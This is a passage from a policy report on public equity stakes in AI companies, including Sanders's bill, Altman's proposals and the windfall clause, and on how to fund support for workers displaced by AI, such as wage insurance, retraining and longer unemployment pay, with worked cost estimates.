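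Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that the fund could regularly sell shares without losing its influence. That would work for a few years, but if dividends were negligible and the fund sold 5% of its shares each year, its stake would shrink from 50% to about 30% in a decade.

In their original paper, Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose keeping the shares and borrowing against them. Borrowing $350 billion a year for five years would create a debt of $1.75 trillion before interest. If AI shares then fell as far as the Nasdaq did after 2000, the fund would shrink from $7 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, and taxpayers would owe the difference between that and the debt. Sanders's claim that the public cannot lose money is therefore true only if the fund never borrows.

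The $7 trillion figure also depends on companies keeping their value after the government breaks them up and takes half the votes. If their value fell by 30%, the payment would drop to about $710, even if the fund had the cash to pay it.

### The cost to new investment

The rule on later share issues could do more economic damage than the first transfer. Suppose an AI company is worth $200 billion after the tax, half of it private and half public, and wants to raise $10 billion. It sells $10 billion of new shares to investors and gives the Treasury the same number for free. The company is now worth $210 billion, of which the Treasury owns $105 billion and the new investors own $10 billion. The original private owners have $95 billion, down from $100 billion.

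They would agree to this only if they expected the $10 billion to create something worth at least $20 billion. A company that borrowed the money or used its own profits would avoid this penalty, so the bill would favour established companies over young ones that have no profits and cannot easily borrow. It would also make paying staff in shares cost the private owners twice as much as paying them in cash.

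Congress could remove the penalty by letting the public stake shrink as a company raises money, or by having the Treasury pay for its new shares like any other investor.

Each company would pay the tax only once, but the tax would also apply to new companies founded after the law passed. Their investors would know from the start that they would have to give up half of any company that succeeded. In the earlier example of ten $100 million investments with a single success, giving up half of the winner's shares would cut the average payout from $108 million to $54 million. That is less than the $100 million invested, so nobody would invest.

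Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that a tax paid in shares would reduce investment, but argue that the boom in AI share prices is probably strong enough to withstand it. This argument is more convincing for companies that already dominate the market than for their future competitors.

### Smaller stakes and voluntary promises

The bill is harsher than the paper that inspired it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz do not want the government to hold a controlling interest, and they propose a one-time tax partly because a yearly tax, even at a low rate, could eventually give the government control. They leave the rate to politicians.

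A company could give the public the same mix of shares that it already has, which is simple but would bring more votes in some companies than in others. It could instead move its AI into a separate company and hand over part of that, but managers could then manipulate the new company's value with no outside shareholders to notice. The bill reduces this risk by requiring a full separation first.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that could invest both in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). Holding both would better protect the fund if AI became cheap, because some of the savings would go to the firms that use it. But OpenAI did not specify where the money for the fund would come from, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026)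 describes its ideas as early and exploratory.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund sold no shares, the public would own about 22% of a company after ten years and half of it, the same share as under Sanders's bill, after 28.

Altman's more recent idea is much smaller. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that he was floating a 5% stake for the US government in each leading AI company, according to Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). It was unclear whether the other companies would agree (trend, 2026, *OpenAI will US-Regierung Anteile übertragen*). If OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth $1 trillion, 5% of both would be $100 billion, and a 5% yearly payout from that would come to about $15 per American.

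President Trump has also talked about partnerships in which the government shares AI companies' profits. He called for a national sovereign wealth fund in a February 2025 executive order, but only Congress can create one. American Action Forum's *AI*, an article on public stakes, says Congress would also have to choose an agency to hold the shares and decide how to use the proceeds. Munis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children.

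The administration's stake in the chipmaker Intel is the best guide to what it might negotiate. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid out. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The public gains if the shares rise, but the government paid for them, so the deal brought in no new money for displaced workers.

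Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call voluntary stakes a mistake. They expect companies to want something in return, such as less regulation, and warn that a later administration could cancel the deal. Their suspicion of companies' motives is reasonable. Giving away 5% of a $1 trillion company costs its shareholders $50 billion, so they gain if the gift prevents a law that would cost them more.

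In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed another voluntary approach, in which AI companies would sign a contract promising to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. The paper's illustrative schedule measures profits against world output, now roughly $120 trillion a year. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. A company earning $500 billion would owe $3.8 billion, and one earning $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion.

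Companies may agree to the clause more easily because they are unlikely to earn enough to owe large payments. If a company sees a 1% chance of earning $2 trillion in some future year, signing costs it $1.7 billion on average for that year. But the clause would raise nothing during the early years of labour replacement, and a government might struggle to enforce it against a company whose profits exceeded 1% of world output.

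| Proposal | What the public gets | How it gets it | Influence over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company | Tax | Votes and board seats |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz's paper | A minority stake | Tax | Depends on the type of share |
| Altman's yearly tax | Shares worth 2.5% of company value each year | Tax | Not specified |
| Altman's reported offer | 5% of each leading AI company | Agreement | Not specified |
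| Intel deal | About 10% for $8.9 billion | Agreement | Little |
| Windfall clause | Part of any enormous profits | Contract | None |

### What Alaska and Norway did differently

Alaska and Norway built their funds from oil. Alaska's constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go to its Permanent Fund. Norway saves the state's net income from oil and gas, which comes mostly from a 78% tax on the industry's profits and from the state's own shares in the fields. Both funds invest in thousands of companies around the world, so that public wealth depends less on oil. Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies, so a crash in their shares would hit the whole fund.

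In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy cites Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who objects that Alaska and Norway saved money from resources they already owned or controlled. The rationale in Sanders's bill is that AI is a public resource too, because developers built it from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. That is a moral argument for a public share, but AI companies are still less dependable than an oil field because they can move abroad.

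The bill would stop some companies from leaving. It would treat an AI company that moved abroad as American if its old shareholders still owned most of it. It would also do so if the managers stayed in the United States and the company kept at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income there, unless it already had substantial business in its new home country. But the bill could not stop founders from starting their next company elsewhere.

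The oil funds are also much larger relative to population. Alaska's holds more than $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, or about $120,000 per resident. Norway's holds roughly $350,000 per resident. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,000 per American.

Norway's governments aim to spend about 3% of the country's fund a year, roughly its expected return after inflation, and put the money into the general budget. Alaska's legislature can draw 5% of the state fund's average value over five years, and decides each year how to split the money between residents and public services. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 payments used less than a fifth of the money drawn from the fund, so drawing 5% a year does not guarantee large payments to residents.

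Sanders's bill would average the fund's value over only one year. If AI shares halved at the start of a year and stayed there, the payment would fall from $1,020 to $510 within that year. With a five-year average, it would fall to about $920 in the first year, which would give households and the government more time to adjust.

The two oil funds also keep politicians further from company decisions. Norway's central bank runs the country's fund under rules from the finance ministry and may hold at most 10% of the votes in any listed company. A state corporation runs Alaska's fund, and the governor appoints its trustees. Both funds aim mainly for a good return at acceptable risk.

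A government that wants steady income for displaced workers should hold small stakes in many companies and pay out less than the expected return. Influence over AI developers requires large stakes in a few companies, which makes the income less reliable.

### The state as owner and regulator

Conflict of interest is the most serious objection to large stakes. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that companies could use the government's seat on their boards to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. DeHaven notes that the government also buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can sue them.

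The amounts at stake could affect regulation even without corruption. If a safety rule reduced AI companies' share prices by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and its yearly payment would fall by about $100 per person. Voters who received the money would have a reason to oppose the rule.

The bill contains some protections. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and the fund could not bail out failing AI companies. Since the commission's goals include public safety, it would have grounds to accept a lower share price. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, whose design shields it from political pressure. But Congress would decide how to spend the payout, so its members would still have a reason to want a high share price.

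The American Action Forum also expects weaker competition, because representatives of one owner would sit on the boards of rival companies. US law already bars a person from serving as a director of two large competitors. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same goals.

Common ownership is not illegal in itself, and large index funds already hold shares in most of the big technology companies. But their stakes are far below 50%, and they do not normally choose the directors. Non-voting shares would avoid most of this problem, but they would not give the public the influence that Sanders wants.

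The forum also warns that businesses might choose an AI supplier for its relationship with the White House instead of its product. This risk is greater under Trump's approach than Sanders's, because a government that negotiates with companies one at a time can favour some over others. Sanders's tax would take the same share of every large AI company, so it would not give any supplier that advantage.

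Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that public owners might delay some kinds of AI development, but consider such delays less harmful than what AI is already doing. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that succeeded in an economy where the state has a larger role. One company is weak evidence, especially since DeepSeek has not disclosed its full relationship with the Chinese government.

### Countries without AI companies

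A country that imports its AI cannot make a foreign parent company issue shares to it. It could demand shares in the local subsidiary, but these are worth little if the subsidiary reports only a small fixed margin, as in the Indian data-centre example.

It can, however, buy foreign shares on the stock market. Norway's fund owns more than 1% of Nvidia, Microsoft and several other large American technology companies. Unlike with a tax paid in shares, the government has to pay full price.

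Suppose AI replaces 100,000 workers who each cost their employers $50,000 a year, and the government's revenue per job falls from 30% of that cost to 12%, as in the worked job. The government would lose $900 million a year. To replace that from a fund paying out 3% a year, as Norway's does, it would need $30 billion. A government that borrowed the $30 billion would spend much or all of the payout on interest, so this option suits countries that already have reserves or public pension funds.

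For those countries, AI shares can work as insurance. Suppose a public pension fund moves $10 billion into AI companies. If AI replaces workers faster than investors expect and the shares triple, the fund gains $20 billion while wage tax revenue falls. If the shares halve because companies use less AI than expected, the fund loses $5 billion, but more workers keep their jobs.

Shares in AI developers fail as insurance if AI becomes so cheap that the developers earn little, because the shares would fall while workers lost their jobs. Holding shares in companies around the world, including those that use AI, gives better protection, since some of those companies would keep part of what they save on wages.

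A country with neither reserves nor AI companies would have to depend on other countries or on companies' promises. O'Keefe and colleagues intended the windfall clause to benefit all of humanity, so poorer countries could receive some of the money. But those countries would have no say over when the payments began, and their finance ministries could not budget for the money.

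## Spending the revenue on displaced workers

A government that raises money for displaced workers has to decide who qualifies, what they receive, for how long, and what starts and stops the payments. The United States spent sixty years answering these questions for workers who lost their jobs to imports, and that record is the most useful evidence on supporting workers who lose theirs to AI.

### How Trade Adjustment Assistance missed most of its workers

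Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962. The program eventually offered retraining, longer unemployment pay and help with the cost of moving. At first, workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, reports that officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in more than six years. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and by 1980 officials were approving 81% of claims. The Reagan administration then took a harder line, and the approval rate fell below 15%.

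Even the looser test missed most of the people it was meant for. Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the 2000s, but TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Leibenluft, a former White House budget official, concludes that administrators put more effort into excluding ineligible workers than into enrolling eligible ones. In the 2004 election, voters punished the incumbent party more for trade-related job losses in places where officials had turned down more applicants.

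Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lapsed in July 2022 because Congress did not renew it. The Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) reports that by March 2025 the government held 1,147 petitions, covering 192,296 workers, that it had no power to investigate. Congress had usually renewed TAA as part of a bargain over trade deals, so workers lost support when lawmakers stopped making those bargains. The *TAA Modernization Act* (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, March 2026), a bill, would restore the programme and let a single worker file a petition.

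### Proving that AI took a job

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) investigators could at least look for lost orders or a factory that had moved abroad. Even so, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) note in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* that investigators needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. Some approved far more petitions than others in the same industry.

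It can be hard to tell whether AI caused a job loss. Suppose a publisher dismisses 30 of its 100 editors in a year when it adopts AI, loses a large client and sends some work to contractors. The publisher, the editors and a government official could each honestly explain the job losses differently.

A government that has both a layoff levy and a support programme should decide separately whether an employer owes the levy and whether a worker qualifies for support. The levy gives employers reason to deny that AI caused a layoff, while the programme gives workers reason to say that it did. If one certificate decided both, employers would contest it and workers would wait for their money in the meantime.

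The simplest alternative is to cover everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason. Leibenluft favours this as the main form of support, partly because it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker replaced by AI much more than a low-paid worker whose restaurant closed. Covering everyone costs more, and some of the money goes to people who would soon have found similar work.

Dynan and colleagues suggest limiting the more expensive help to people with signs of a lasting loss:

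| Test | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|
| The worker lost the job in a mass layoff | Staff at small firms, and people whom large firms dismiss a few at a time |
| Employment in the occupation is shrinking | People replaced by AI in an occupation that is still growing |
| The worker's next job pays much less | People who find no new job |

Deciding eligibility by occupation is probably the best starting point for AI, because the same kind of job may disappear from thousands of firms at once. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed that the Labor Department keep a list of occupations affected by automation and combine it with information about each job loss. Workers in a listed occupation could qualify immediately, and others could apply by showing evidence of a mass layoff or a large fall in pay.

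Speed matters because long spells out of work reduce later earnings. Some TAA workers waited months or years for help. Leibenluft recommends legal deadlines for agencies and would let people in high-risk occupations start training before they lose their jobs.

### Longer unemployment pay

American states generally pay laid-off workers about half their old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. The programme already exists and pays workers regardless of why their jobs disappeared, so a government could expand it quickly.

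Unemployment insurance has limited reach. *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (Chao, 2026) cites official figures showing that only 26% of unemployed people in 2022 had applied for benefits since leaving their last job. That figure includes people who resigned, who usually do not qualify, so the rate among laid-off workers is probably higher. The self-employed and many gig workers have no cover.

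Someone who has to change occupation may also need more than 26 weeks of benefits. The usual objection to longer benefits is that people search less hard for work. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that search effort rises as benefits are about to run out, but also work showing that benefits should be more generous when jobs are scarce. If ten people are competing for one vacancy, making all ten search harder mostly changes who gets it. A reasonable compromise is to pay benefits for longer to workers from shrinking occupations and ask them to train or look for work in other fields.

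Unemployment pay stops when a worker takes a new job, even a badly paid one. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, estimates that workers who lose a job after many years with one employer typically earn 15% to 25% less each year for the rest of their careers, a total loss of about $220,000. Most of that loss comes after unemployment pay has ended.

### Wage insurance

From 2009, TAA's wage insurance gave workers aged 50 and over half the gap between their old wage and a lower new one for up to two years. It paid at most $10,000 in total, and workers qualified only if the new job paid $50,000 or less. A worker whose annual wage fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year.

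The age limit let Hyman and colleagues measure the effect of the insurance. People who lose their jobs at 49 and at 51 are similar in most respects, so a jump in employment at 50 suggests that the insurance made a difference. They followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Some other benefits, such as disability insurance, also become easier to get at around 50, so the researchers subtracted the change at that age among workers whose TAA petitions the government had rejected.

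Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, and the effect faded to zero after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, excluding the insurance payments, than workers who just missed the age limit, who earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people settled for worse jobs, but eligible workers were no more likely to change industry, as supporters had hoped they would be.

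The programme more than paid for itself. Payments and administration cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, while the government gained about $10,800 from lower unemployment pay and higher tax receipts. Slightly more than half of the gain came from savings on unemployment pay, which TAA workers could draw for much longer than most Americans can. A general programme would therefore save less on benefits, but the extra tax alone, roughly $5,000, exceeded the cost.

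It is less clear that this would hold for millions of people. Employers did not know which applicants qualified for TAA's wage insurance. *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), by the same researchers, warns that employers might offer lower pay if everyone qualified. Insured workers could also take jobs that others would have got. The effects were similar in areas with high and low unemployment, which is somewhat reassuring, but the study provides little evidence about 30-year-olds or a national shortage of jobs.

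The deadline for finding work and the way people enrol also matter. A Canadian trial offered a more generous 75% of the gap between old and new wages, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks, and its effects were modest. In the American study, more than 30% of eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks. Only about half of TAA workers knew that wage insurance existed, so a new programme should enrol people automatically when they claim unemployment pay.

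TAA's limits would exclude many of the people whom AI may displace. A lawyer whose salary fell from $200,000 to $90,000 would receive nothing, because the new job pays more than the $50,000 limit. Raising that limit but keeping the $10,000 cap would replace less than 5% of the lawyer's lost pay over two years. Such a small payment seems right for a public programme with limited money, since the lawyer would still earn more than most of the taxpayers funding it.

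### Retraining

General retraining has a weaker record. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica compared TAA participants with similar unemployed people. After four years the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings but had not made up for the time spent training. Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* uses the evaluation to argue that Congress should let the programme expire.

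The evaluation covered only four years, including the Great Recession, and people who chose to join TAA may have differed from those who did not. Hyman (2022), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided the second problem by comparing workers whose petitions went to strict investigators with those whose petitions went to lenient ones. Assignment to investigators was close to random, so the comparison shows the effect of approval. Using data on 300,000 workers, he found that approved workers earned $50,000 more over ten years. They gave up about $10,000 while training, and the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. Leibenluft reports that the gains faded only in states where training was short.

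The best results come from programmes that train people for particular industries with local vacancies. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised trials in which these programmes raised earnings by 12% to 34%, mostly by getting people into better-paid industries and occupations. The programmes screen applicants and provide support alongside the teaching. They serve low-wage workers, so the results may not apply to an accountant who wants to return to a $90,000 salary.

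*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues) found that, for workers in occupations exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. Most of it came from moving into occupations less exposed to AI. This is encouraging, but a job that was hard for AI to do in 2024 may not stay that way, so short courses that people can repeat are safer than long ones.

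Training is also expensive. TAA provided an average of $13,000 in training and $23,000 in income support per worker, compared with about $5,600 per recipient for wage insurance. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that TAA and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects in Virginia. A ministry with little money should therefore offer wage insurance first, especially to older workers, and spend its training budget where employers have vacancies.

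### What three packages would cost

Suppose AI displaces 3 million American workers in a year, each earning $60,000. Suppose also that half are still unemployed after 26 weeks and that 60% eventually find jobs paying $48,000, a 20% pay cut in the middle of The Hamilton Project's range. Dynan and colleagues also use 3 million in their scenario with moderate job losses, but for the number of people out of work at any one time.

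1. **Longer unemployment pay.** Benefits average about $5,000 a quarter. Another 26 weeks for 1.5 million people costs $15 billion.
2. **Wage insurance.** The pay gap is $12,000 a year, so covering half of it for two years costs $12,000 per worker. For 1.8 million workers, that is $21.6 billion.
3. **A universal payment.** Giving $15,000 a year to all 343 million residents costs $5.1 trillion a year, which is close to everything the federal government now spends apart from defence and interest.

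If AI displaced another 3 million people every year, the first two packages would settle at the same yearly cost. Wage insurance would cost $7,200 for each of the 3 million workers, but it might recover some of that. It would pay for itself if it saved at least two-thirds of the $10,800 per worker in Hyman and colleagues' study.

The table compares these costs with what some of the taxes and funds in earlier sections would raise. It assumes that AI does the 3 million jobs for 40% of the old wage, or $72 billion a year in total.

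| Source of money | Yearly revenue | Share of longer unemployment pay | Share of wage insurance | Share of universal payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% levy on the AI that does these jobs | $2.2 billion | 14% | 10% | 0.04% |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic, worth $1 trillion each, with a 5% payout | $5 billion | 33% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 10% levy on the AI that does these jobs | $7.2 billion | 48% | 33% | 0.1% |
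| 5.1% robot tax on $500 billion of equipment | $25.5 billion | All | All | 0.5% |
| 1% tax on half of all consumption | $95 billion | All | All | 2% |

A robot tax could cover either of the first two packages, but not the $36.6 billion cost of both. A small consumption tax could easily cover both. Raising workers' payroll taxes by about a third of a percentage point could too, though it would make employing people slightly more expensive. Dynan and colleagues suggest taxing employed workers partly to answer the complaint that wage insurance is unfair, since it pays some people more than colleagues on the same wage who never earned more. This difference is easier to defend if everyone has paid into the scheme.

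### The case for and against a universal payment

The universal payment would require a 27% tax on everything Americans buy, on top of existing taxes. The net burden would be smaller because people would get $15,000 back. Someone who spends about $55,000 a year would break even, and those who spend less would gain. But the government would still have to collect the full tax, and less than 1% of the payments would go to the 3 million displaced workers. Each of those workers would receive slightly less than the poverty line for a single person.

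Supporters point out that a universal payment needs no test of who lost a job or why, so it would not repeat TAA's mistake of turning away people who needed help. Some would also use it to replace existing benefits, but Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that this would shift money towards childless, working-age people without disabilities and towards middle-income households. Poorer people would lose out unless the government spent much more in total.

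Another objection is that people might work less. Studies of smaller payments have found modest to moderate reductions in work, but these would matter little if AI had left too few jobs anyway. The case for a universal payment is therefore strongest if most people lose paid work, since limiting it to displaced workers would then exclude hardly anyone. Until then, a payment limited to displaced workers helps them more for the same money. Chao suggests an income floor of this kind but doesn't set an amount. At $15,000 a year for each of the 3 million displaced workers, it would cost $45 billion a year.

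### Saving up, and what triggers the payments

An AI levy would raise the least at the start, when workers first need help. Suppose AI displaces 3 million people every year and the government sets aside $36.6 billion for each year's group to cover the first two packages. A 10% levy would raise only $7.2 billion in the first year. By the fifth year, when AI does 15 million jobs, the levy would raise $36 billion, almost enough to cover that year's group. The shortfall over the first four years would total about $74 billion.

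The government could cover the shortfall by starting to collect the tax early. Weinberg also proposes this, but because nobody yet knows what form the support should take. A 10% surcharge on $150 billion a year of AI use would raise $75 billion in five years. Borrowing would also work. State unemployment funds already borrow from the federal government when they run out of money, and employers repay the loans later through higher taxes. But if the government saves early, lawmakers do not have to agree to a new tax during a slump.

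Revenue set aside for displaced workers may never reach them. The 1974 trade law set up a trust fund for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) that was meant to grow with imports, but Leibenluft notes that the government never put it into effect. A later Congress can also rewrite the law that protects a fund, or cut ordinary unemployment support by as much as the fund pays out, so that displaced workers gain nothing.

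Tying support to a levy creates another risk, because the levy's revenue may fall. If the levy halves the number of new layoffs by discouraging automation, the lost revenue does little harm, since fewer people need help. But if employers avoid the levy by running open-weight models, or if AI prices collapse, revenue falls while layoffs continue. Support should therefore be a legal entitlement, with general taxation covering any shortfall in the levy.

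Payments also need a trigger that suits lasting job losses. The permanent Extended Benefits programme in the United States adds 13 weeks of unemployment pay when the share of insured workers claiming benefits in a state passes 5%. Under its main rule, the share must also be at least 20% higher than the average for the same period in the previous two years. That works for a recession, but if AI pushed the share from 3% to 5.5% and kept it there, the extra weeks would stop in the third year, even though jobs would be just as hard to find.

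The unemployment trigger in the Casar bill has a different problem, since displaced workers who take worse jobs do not raise unemployment. A trigger based on occupations would fit AI better. For example, extra support could start when employment in an occupation falls by 5% in a year and stop only after employment has been stable for two years. People who already qualified would keep their full two years of wage insurance, so they would know how long their support would last.

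### Jobs instead of cash

Many people want work as well as an income. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots doing almost any job better and more cheaply than people. Two-thirds thought this would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. In that case, 39% preferred to provide an income through guaranteed public jobs and 31% through a universal payment.

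In an experiment in a refugee camp, work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. Job loss can also damage health. Men who lose jobs they have held for a long time have much higher mortality in the following year, and their mortality remains higher for at least two decades.

But part of the harm of unemployment may come from social expectations. A German study found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with life when they retired, although they still had no job. If far fewer people worked, not working might carry less stigma, and cash might come closer to replacing what a job provides.

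Public jobs have a precedent in the 1930s, when two federal programmes each employed about 3 million people, out of a labour force of about 50 million. Construction now needs more skill and equipment, so Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people, since many families want this care but cannot afford it. Three million jobs that each paid $40,000 a year and cost another $10,000 to run would cost $150 billion a year. The government would recover about $36 billion of that by taxing the wages at 30%.

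That is still several times the cost of longer unemployment pay and wage insurance combined. Public jobs are worth the money if displaced workers would otherwise stay out of work for years, but much less so if they would soon find private jobs. They could also be a poor match for people's skills, and a former software developer may not want to work in a nursing home.

Dynan and colleagues also suggest encouraging earlier retirement and shorter working weeks to free up jobs. This helps displaced workers only if they can do the jobs that open up, and a customer service agent cannot take over from a retiring electrician without training.

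### Workers whose governments collect none of the revenue

Suppose an American bank employs call-centre staff in the Philippines through a local contractor, and then replaces them with AI. The bank's saving and the AI supplier's profit arise in the United States. Even a tax on AI tokens charged in the customer's country would go to the American government, because the bank is the customer. The Philippine government loses the taxes the workers paid and has to support them.

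Supporting these workers would cost little by rich-country standards. If 100,000 of them had each earned $6,000 a year, paying them half their old wage for a year would cost $300 million, about 4% of the $7.2 billion that a 10% levy would raise in the example above. The United States could share that much without noticeably reducing support at home, but voters who want help for American workers may see little reason to, and TAA never covered workers abroad.

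A country in this position could apply Weinberg's idea to itself and start saving before the jobs disappear. If its outsourcing firms exported $30 billion of services a year, a 1% charge on those exports would raise $300 million a year, enough to support another 100,000 workers for each year of saving. The charge would make its call centres slightly more expensive than those in rival countries and might speed up automation a little, but 1% is small compared with what AI could save the customers.

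The government would also need a way to pay people. Where most people work informally, employers file no records of who lost a job or what it paid, so wage insurance would be unworkable. A flat payment to everyone in the affected districts would be easier to run, and at local wage levels it would cost far less per person than the American version.
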